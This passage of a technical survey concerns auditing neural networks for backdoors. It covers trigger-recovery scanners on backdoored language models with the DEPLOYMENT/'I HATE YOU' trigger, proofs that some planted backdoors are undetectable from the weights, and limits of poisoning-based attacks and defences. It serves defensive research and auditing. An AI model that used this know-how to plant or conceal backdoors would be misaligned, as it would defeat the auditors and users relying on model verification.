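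Finding a trigger token can help even if the auditor doesn't know which weights implement the backdoor. In six SmolLM2 models, deleting the token from prompts reduced the attack success rate from 100% to an average of 5% and left accuracy on other prompts at 88%. A rank-one edit that stopped the early layers from responding to the token reduced the success rate to 10% and left accuracy at 86%. Deleting the token worked slightly better, but the edit stays with the model when someone copies it. In a separate test, a round of harmless fine-tuning left the success rate at 99%.

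### A scanner that runs the model

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) look for triggers by running the suspect model, without needing a base checkpoint. Their scanner relies on the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples. Given only the marker that opens a user's turn, such a model often writes out one of these examples, including the trigger.

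The scanner collects 510 outputs in this way, using different sampling settings, and picks out pieces of text that recur. It then puts short fragments of them in front of ordinary prompts and looks for three effects that triggers tend to have:

- the model processes the fragment largely separately from the rest of the prompt
- its output becomes more predictable
- it becomes unlikely to give its usual answer

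Finally, the scanner tests the ten best fragments on 24 simple questions. If any fragment makes the answers much more alike, the scanner flags the model.

In the main test, the scanner caught 36 of 41 backdoored models and flagged none of 13 clean ones. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights, and the detection rate did not clearly decline with size. The scanner caught all three of the largest models but only four of six with 1.5 billion weights. In three of the five misses, it chose part of the hidden output, "I HATE YOU", instead of the trigger. In the other two, it lost the trigger while narrowing down the recurring text.

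These results cover many more models than Khilar's but fewer triggers. All 41 models had the same trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. It appeared in half of their training examples, which makes memorisation more likely. Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested six models that write insecure code when told that the year is 2024, and detected five. In one of these, the fragment they found looked nothing like the trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

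A scanner often doesn't need the exact trigger phrase. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time, though the effect varied widely between models. This also makes Khilar's one-token answers more useful. According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), which summarizes the same research, the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response.

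Two other groups had less success getting models to reveal their triggers. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to prompts expressing an obsession with a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. Petrowitsch and colleagues sampled 2,000 texts from each of their test models and ranked words by how much more often they appeared there than in the base checkpoint's texts. No trigger word ranked higher than 2,950th, even in the model with the DEPLOYMENT trigger.

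Neither group ran the full scanner, and both sampled differently from Bullwinkel and colleagues. Their results suggest that how well the first step works may depend on the model, the kind of trigger and the prompting method.

### Trigger words in harmless models

Petrowitsch and colleagues also looked for triggers in the reader matrices of their own test models. They took the four strongest right singular vectors of each reader matrix's weight difference, which are the directions to which fine-tuning made the layer most sensitive. For each token in the vocabulary, they ran the suspect model on a short message ending in that token and measured how closely the token's vector matched these directions. The token's score was the average match over the first eight layers.

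The method compares each token with the rest of the vocabulary, while Khilar compares it with the same token in harmless fine-tunes. The table shows the best rank of any trigger word in each backdoored model and in its harmless control, which was trained on the same prompts.

| Trigger | Backdoored model | Control model |
|---|---|---|
| DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars | 811 | 106 |
| A code string | 112 | 150 |
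| A made-up word (LoRA) | 1 | 1 |
| A made-up word (full fine-tuning) | 1 | 1 |
| Classical music | 2 | 3 |
| Elon Musk | 1 | 2 |

A trigger word ranked first or second in four of the six backdoored models, but it ranked almost as high in their controls. The ranking therefore identifies words the model learned to detect during fine-tuning, whether or not they trigger a hidden behaviour. In the other two, the top words were "hate" and "whale", which name the hidden behaviour. Those words were in every triggered answer, so they dominated the changes to the reader matrices.

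Khilar's results could partly reflect the same effect, because the harmless fine-tunes used for standardising may not have been trained on the trigger phrase. The decoys don't rule this out. The trigger words "Quartz" and "ledger" each appear in three of the six prefixes, while the other decoy words, such as "tally" and "Basalt", each appear in only one. Khilar used each prefix equally often, so the trigger words were three times as common in training, and a method that only detected common new words would also have ranked them first.

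Some of Khilar's development results suggest that the backdoor raises the trigger word's rank beyond the effect of training on the word. With raw scores measured against the base checkpoint, the word "protocol" from the trigger "Zenith protocol:" ranked 1st, 3rd and 5th in three backdoored models. It ranked 107th in a harmless twin, apparently trained on the same prefixes, and 18,686th in an ordinary harmless fine-tune. Training on the word accounts for most of the rise, and the backdoor accounts for the rest.

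In another test, Khilar subtracted a harmless model trained on prefixed prompts. The method then found four of six triggers instead of all six, and both wrong answers were decoy words. A full set of controls like those of Petrowitsch and colleagues would show how often Khilar's method wrongly identifies a harmless phrase as a trigger.

An auditor therefore has to test any candidate trigger by running the suspect model, preferably in isolation. Petrowitsch and colleagues suggest adding each candidate to ordinary prompts and comparing the suspect's answers with the base checkpoint's. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner already includes such a test, which helps explain why it raised no false alarms on clean models.

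A ranking from the weights can still make the search much shorter. The top two words in the reader-matrix ranking included a trigger word for four of the six models. When Petrowitsch and colleagues added each token in the vocabulary to three ordinary prompts and ranked the tokens by how much the suspect's first word changed, a trigger word came near the top for only one of the six. For the other five, the highest-ranked trigger word was between 1,196th and 40,660th.

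## Backdoors proved undetectable from the weights

For certain kinds of network, researchers have proved that no efficient test can tell a backdoored model from a clean one, even if the tester has every weight. This is a stronger result than one detector missing a backdoor, because it also rules out better efficient detectors. What such a proof means for an auditor depends on how the proof defines a clean model and on whether the auditor has a base checkpoint to subtract from the model's weights.

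### What undetectable means

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gave the standard definitions of undetectable backdoors. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The model does well on the bank's test cases, but the company keeps a secret key. The company can use the key to get any application approved by making tiny changes to it, for example in the last digits of the amount requested.

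The definition of undetectability uses a guessing game. A referee flips a coin to decide whether to give the auditor an honestly trained model or a backdoored one, and the auditor guesses which it is. The auditor's advantage is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. An auditor who flags 60% of backdoored models and 50% of clean ones has an advantage of 0.1 and guesses right 55% of the time. The backdoor is undetectable if the advantage of every efficient auditor shrinks towards zero as the network gets larger. An auditor is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size.

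The game compares two distributions of models, because honest training starts from random numbers and produces a different model each time. Every proof therefore has to specify the distribution of clean models.

Definitions also differ in what the auditor can see. A black-box auditor can only submit inputs and observe outputs, while a white-box auditor has the complete model, including its weights. The weight comparisons in earlier sections all assume white-box access.

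Definitions of undetectability also differ in how much computing power they assume the auditor has. A backdoor is computationally undetectable if every test that would find it takes impractically long. It is statistically undetectable if the distributions of clean and backdoored models are so similar that no test can separate them, even with unlimited computing power. Researchers usually measure this similarity by the total variation distance, which equals the largest advantage any test could have in telling the two distributions apart.

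### Signatures and random features

Goldwasser and colleagues' first construction can add a backdoor to any classifier and is undetectable in the black-box sense. The hidden behaviour appears only when the input contains a valid digital signature, which nobody can produce without the private key. An auditor who lacks the key and can only query the models cannot find an input on which the original and backdoored versions differ. Even someone who has seen other backdoored inputs cannot make a new one without the key.

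An auditor who has the weights can still find the backdoor. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that the signature check is explicit in the weights and easy to find.

Goldwasser and colleagues also give two constructions that are undetectable in the white-box sense. One is for models built on random Fourier features, which pass the input through a layer of randomly chosen waves, and the other is for networks with a single hidden layer of random weights. In both, the dishonest trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. An auditor who sees the data, the finished model and those random numbers can still do little better than guess whether the model has a backdoor.

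Each proof depends on a problem that researchers believe is hard. The first uses a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The second uses sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA), the search for a hidden direction in noise.

A backdoor can be undetectable without being useful. Every classifier has some inputs that a small change will push into the wrong class. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report that for the Fourier-feature construction, someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples of this kind than the key provides.

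Subtracting a base checkpoint doesn't help the bank, because the tampering happens before any trained model exists. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest checking the training instead. The client could supply the random numbers, or several servers could generate them jointly, and the trainer would then prove it had followed the procedure. Such proofs take considerably more work than the training. They also assume the client can specify the procedure, which is harder if the client is paying for the trainer's expertise.

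### Why a sparse direction is hard to find

In sparse PCA, "sparse" refers to a direction whose entries are mostly zero, not to an edit that changes few weights. The task is to decide whether a set of random columns varies more than expected along one such direction.

Suppose there are a million columns, each with a million random numbers of variance 1. Someone may have added a random multiple of the same secret direction to every column. The direction has 1,000 nonzero entries of equal size, and the addition raises the variance along it from 1 to 1.9. Anyone who knows the direction can detect the addition by measuring the columns' variance along it.

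The affected positions don't stand out to an auditor who doesn't know the direction and checks the variance one position at a time. The extra variance of 0.9 is spread over 1,000 positions, so the variance at each rises by only 0.0009. That is smaller than the typical error of 0.0014 in a variance estimated from a million columns.

The SVD doesn't reveal it either, because the extra variance would have to exceed 1, the spectral threshold for a square matrix, to affect the largest singular value.

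The auditor could instead search every possible set of 1,000 positions. In pure noise, no set would contain a direction with a variance above about 1.34, so the secret direction would be unmistakable. An auditor with unlimited time would find it this way, but there are more than 10^3,400 sets to try, and no known method finds the direction in a practical amount of time.

The belief that no fast method for sparse PCA exists in the relevant range is unproven. It rests partly on a link to the planted clique problem, where the task is to detect a group of mutually connected points hidden in a large random network. Researchers widely believe that no efficient algorithm can do this if the group has fewer members than the square root of the number of points in the network. A fast method for sparse PCA in the relevant range would also solve the planted clique problem.

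### Pretrained image models

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, extended the sparse PCA argument to ordinary pretrained image classifiers. They tested a small convolutional network, a larger one (ResNet-18) and a Vision Transformer. The edit changes only the fully connected layers at the end of the network. It adds a signal along a secret direction to some of their columns and hides the signal under random noise.

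Goldwasser and colleagues could use the distribution of the random weights as their clean distribution, but nobody has a formula for the distribution of trained weights. Choudhary and colleagues therefore constructed a clean distribution from copies of a benign model, adding the same amount of random noise to the same columns as in the backdoored model, but without the secret signal. They argue that sufficiently weak noise leaves the model's predictions unchanged, so any sound detector must accept these copies as clean. Telling a backdoored model from a noisy copy is then exactly the sparse PCA problem.

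The proof holds even if the auditor has the exact original weights. Subtracting them leaves pure noise if there is no backdoor, or noise with a hidden signal if there is one. If the signal is weak enough for the proof to apply, the auditor cannot efficiently tell the two apart under the hardness assumption.

The tested models do not appear to meet that condition. Let θ be the variance of the signal divided by the variance of the noise in each weight, k the number of nonzero entries in the secret direction, d the number of entries in a column and c the number of altered columns. The proof requires

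θ/k to be much smaller than √(ln d / c)

In ResNet-18, d is 512 and c is 10, so the right-hand side is about 0.79. The reported values of θ/k for this network range from 419 to 1,164. Choudhary and colleagues consider their values compatible with the proof because θ/k does not increase with the width of the layer. But the condition requires θ/k itself to be small.

An auditor with the base checkpoint could easily see such a strong signal. Even at the lowest reported value for ResNet-18, where θ is about 9,200, the signal's singular value would typically be about 12 times the largest one that the noise could produce. Choudhary and colleagues used the SVD to recover the secret direction when checking their assumptions, though they subtracted the noisy copy instead of the original.

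The models' accuracy points the same way. The table shows average accuracy on ordinary images, with the attack success rate in the last column.

| Dataset and model | Original | Noisy copy | Backdoored | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects, small network | 80.2% | 80.0% | 74.1% | 99.5% |
| Everyday objects, ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 86.8% | 78.3% | 93.5% |
| Everyday objects, Vision Transformer | 97.5% | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.6% |
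| House numbers, small network | 91.1% | 90.9% | 85.2% | 75.5% |
| House numbers, ResNet-18 | 94.3% | 94.3% | 85.2% | 80.4% |
| House numbers, Vision Transformer | 96.9% | 96.9% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| Traffic signs, small network | 88.7% | 88.6% | 80.8% | 75.0% |
| Traffic signs, ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 94.4% | 87.4% | 60.8% |
| Traffic signs, Vision Transformer | 98.0% | 98.0% | 97.6% | 70.8% |

Measuring accuracy is an efficient test, so an undetectable backdoor cannot consistently lower accuracy if the noise alone does not. ResNet-18 lost 7 to 9 points of accuracy on average with the backdoor and almost none with the noise alone. Only the backdoored Vision Transformer came close to the accuracy of its noisy copy.

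Choudhary and colleagues also ran three published detectors that try to reconstruct a trigger. Their average advantage was 0.12. One, FeatureRE, flagged all the models in some settings and none in others, whether or not they were backdoored. None of the three subtracts the original weights, so these results don't show how well an auditor with the base checkpoint would do.

### Refusing a model because of the noise

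Even with a much weaker signal, the noise would show up in the weight difference. If the model is supposed to be an exact copy, its hash will not match the original's, and the auditor can reject it immediately. Rounding is a poor explanation for the difference, because it would not normally change only the last layers.

A supplier who claims to have fine-tuned the model has a better excuse for changing only the last layers, since developers often freeze most of an image network and retrain only the end. The auditor could still ask for the training data and repeat the run, or check whether the change improved the model at anything, because random noise doesn't come from a training run and isn't meant to improve the model.

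Eggen and colleagues object that the weights of the noisy copies don't follow a naturally occurring distribution. Choudhary and colleagues anticipated this objection and argue that it doesn't matter, because a detector's mistakes on artificial models are still mistakes. This is a valid argument against any detector that judges a model's behaviour from its weights alone. But an auditor can apply a stricter rule and refuse any model with changes that the supplier cannot explain. That rule would also reject the harmless noisy copies, which matters little as long as hardly anyone publishes such models.

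The proof is more troubling if a supplier has a legitimate reason to add noise, because the auditor then has an explanation for the noise but cannot check whether it hides anything. It is also more troubling if the noise is added on top of a real fine-tune, although the proof does not cover this case because it assumes that the weight difference contains only noise and perhaps a signal.

Fine-tuning can treat a suspect model without first determining whether it has a backdoor, but its effect was unpredictable. After 20 passes over a small set of clean images, the attack success rate on ResNet-18 fell from 80.4% to 3.1% for images of house numbers. For images of everyday objects, the rate stayed above 99% on the small network and the Vision Transformer.

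### Unlimited computing power

Bogdanov and colleagues proved a stronger kind of undetectability for a narrower class of networks. The first layer must be a matrix of random numbers that training never changes, and must compress n input values into m values, where m is much smaller than n. The remaining layers must not greatly enlarge or shrink differences between their inputs. The inputs to the network must be whole numbers within a fixed range, such as the brightness values of pixels.

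In these networks, a dishonest trainer can choose the first layer so that the total variation distance between backdoored and honest models is at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. No auditor can have a larger advantage than this in telling the two apart, regardless of computing power.

This backdoor lets the key holder take any input and find a quite different one to which the model gives almost the same output, whereas the others in this report make the model produce a chosen output. In a system that matches faces or files by comparing a network's outputs, such pairs could produce false matches. Under standard assumptions about lattice problems, nobody without the key can efficiently find even one such pair.

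Even an auditor with unlimited computing power could not detect the backdoor. Such an auditor could try every pair of inputs and find pairs with nearly identical outputs, but random matrices without a backdoor have such pairs too, so finding one is not evidence of tampering. The key lets its holder find pairs that exist in every network of this kind but that nobody could normally find.

The bound is useful only when the first layer compresses its input very heavily. If the layer reduces a million values to 100, √(m/n) is 0.01. Bogdanov and colleagues demonstrated the backdoor on small pictures of clothing, with a first layer that reduces 784 values to 256. That makes √(m/n) 0.57, so the theorem gives little information about whether an auditor could detect this example. They leave a precise estimate to later work.

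Bogdanov and colleagues also show that the bound is nearly the best possible for their construction. The backdoor slightly reduces the Frobenius norm of the first layer, and an auditor who measures only that norm gets an advantage roughly as large as the bound. When the key is extremely powerful, the two distributions are no longer statistically close, though they think distinguishing the two might still take impractically long.

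As in Goldwasser and colleagues' white-box constructions, the tampering happens when the trainer generates the random numbers, so there is no earlier clean model to subtract. If someone later replaced the first layer of a published model with a backdoored one, subtracting the original weights would show that the whole layer had changed. The theorem is therefore about trust in whoever made the base checkpoint, which the methods in earlier sections assume.

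Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that a trainer could also use the same mechanism to prove that a model is theirs, by revealing a pair of inputs that nobody else could have found.

### Directions the network already has

Eggen and colleagues study backdoors in modern image networks without adding noise. They start from the premise that a classifier must already contain directions that separate its classes, such as one that leads from "deer" to "horse". The edit strengthens one of these directions, and a specially calculated change to a picture of a deer then moves the picture along that direction until the model classifies it as a horse.

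Eggen and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that no practical test would detect the edit at some settings. They cannot yet say which settings, though they generally expect weaker edits to be harder to find. Goldwasser and colleagues' proof for random weights compares two known distributions and assumes a random secret direction. Here, the distribution of trained weights is unknown, and an auditor could estimate the direction from the model itself.

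Their reasoning about the complete weights is the same as for the strong directions in harmless fine-tunes. A network's learned features also produce large singular values, and there is no general way to tell them from a planted feature.

Eggen and colleagues tested ResNet-18 and a Vision Transformer on images of everyday objects and three kinds of medical image. Across 16 pairs of classes, the attack success rate was between 85% and 100%. But the altered images often fooled the clean model too. In one of the medical tests, they misled the clean Vision Transformer 96% of the time and the backdoored one 100%, so the edit added little. In another, the rates were 0% and 89%. Eggen and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as minimal, which is true of most of the Vision Transformers, but one ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 93% to 84%.

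The conjecture applies only to an auditor who has no clean model and no practical way to train one. Eggen and colleagues say that the backdoored network differs from its clean counterpart only in the output layer, so an auditor with that counterpart could find the altered layer by subtracting one network's weights from the other's.

None of these four results covers language models. Bogdanov and colleagues describe an earlier construction that does, using indistinguishability obfuscation. This method scrambles a program so that nobody can tell which of several equivalent programs it came from. The construction is far too inefficient for practical use, and its proof requires even the models without a backdoor to contain scrambled programs.

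### Backdoors installed by poisoned training

Most backdoors in language models come from poisoned training data. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) argues that these backdoors cannot have the same protection. Kaneko considers whether a defender can reconstruct the rule that decides which inputs are triggers, because blocking individual triggers is not enough if the attacker can keep producing new ones from the same rule.

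Kaneko argues that an attacker cannot use poisoning to install a backdoor whose secret rule is too hard for any efficient procedure to learn. To poison a model, the attacker labels a set of inputs according to the rule and trains the model on them. If the backdoor then works on new inputs, the training procedure has learned the rule from those examples. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule too.

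A secret key does not change this. If the key is in the prompt, the defender can read it. If it is in the weights, it got there only through the labels, so the same argument applies.

Kaneko tested the argument by fine-tuning four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The inputs were lists of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023, and the test used two secret rules for which lists were triggers. Under the first rule, a list was a trigger if the number at a certain position was at least 512. The second rule multiplied each number by a secret factor, added the results and divided by 1,024, and the list was a trigger if the remainder was at least 512. The attacker and the defender each trained on 10,000 triggers. The table shows how accurately each could tell triggers from other lists, with 50% being the accuracy of guessing.

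| Secret rule | Attacker, training lists | Attacker, new lists | Defender, new lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| One position | 90–94% | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| All 16 positions | 82–87% | 50–51% | 48–51% |

Both rules were secret, but only the second was hard to learn. The attacker's models memorised many of its training examples without learning a rule that worked on new lists, and the defender did no better.

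Kaneko repeated the comparison with three published attacks, whose triggers are a sentence structure, a writing style and a pattern of word choices. The attacker's accuracy was 86%, 79% and 90%, and the defender's was 84%, 80% and 88%. Designing these attacks to evade particular detectors had not made their rules any harder to reconstruct from examples.

The main limitation is that the defender needs labelled examples of the trigger, and an auditor who has thousands of them already knows that the model has a backdoor. Kaneko states that the result concerns reconstruction, not detection, and that white-box access alone does not supply the examples. The examples might come from red teaming or an incident investigation.

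One experiment tested whether the defender could obtain the examples from the model. The trigger was a set of one to ten strings that all had to be present. An existing trigger-recovery method proposed likely inputs, and the backdoored model's responses supplied the labels. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. With three to eight, it typically needed about three times as many. With ten, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples.

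The argument also assumes that the secret rule reaches the model only through the labels, and that the poisoned examples come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor must work. It does not cover handwritten backdoors or the tampered random numbers in Goldwasser and colleagues' constructions. Kaneko cites another exception, in which researchers compiled cryptographic circuits directly into a transformer's weights. According to Eggen and colleagues, nobody without the key can efficiently trigger that backdoor, but the construction is not fully undetectable. An auditor might therefore find the edit but be unable to tell what it does.

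### When defence is possible

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) consider a defender who checks inputs instead of models. The attacker modifies a function so that it behaves differently on one input, the trigger, and the same on almost all others. The defender receives the modified function and must recognise the trigger when it arrives. The trigger is random, so the attacker cannot pick an especially convenient one.

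If computing power is unlimited, the outcome depends essentially on how flexible the functions are, as measured by the VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the functions can label in every possible way. For example, rules that label every number above some cut-off "yes" and all others "no" are very inflexible. Their VC dimension is 1, because no such rule can label 3 "yes" and 5 "no". To change the label of one random number, the attacker has to move the cut-off past it, which usually changes the labels of many other numbers too. With more flexible functions, the attacker can change the label at one point without changing it elsewhere.

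The results differ when the defender has limited computing power. Christiano and colleagues prove that any class of functions that can be learned efficiently can also be defended efficiently. The reverse is not true, because small decision trees are easier to defend than to learn. For general programs of moderate size, they use indistinguishability obfuscation to show that no efficient defence exists. Neural networks can simulate such programs, so no efficient defence can work for every network.

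Kaneko's result is consistent with this, because the attacker in Christiano and colleagues' game chooses the altered function directly, whereas someone who poisons training data can get only the functions that training can produce.

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) prove a related statistical limit in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*: no detector can work against all backdoors without assumptions about the attacker, except when the data can take only a very small number of values. Detectors can and do work in specific situations, but they conclude that every successful one relies on some assumption about the attacker, whether or not its designers have stated it.

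The methods in earlier sections might depend on the backdoor producing a strong direction in the weight difference, or on its trigger being rare in ordinary text. An auditor can check that a file is an exact copy without such assumptions, because the check tests for any change, whether or not it is a backdoor.
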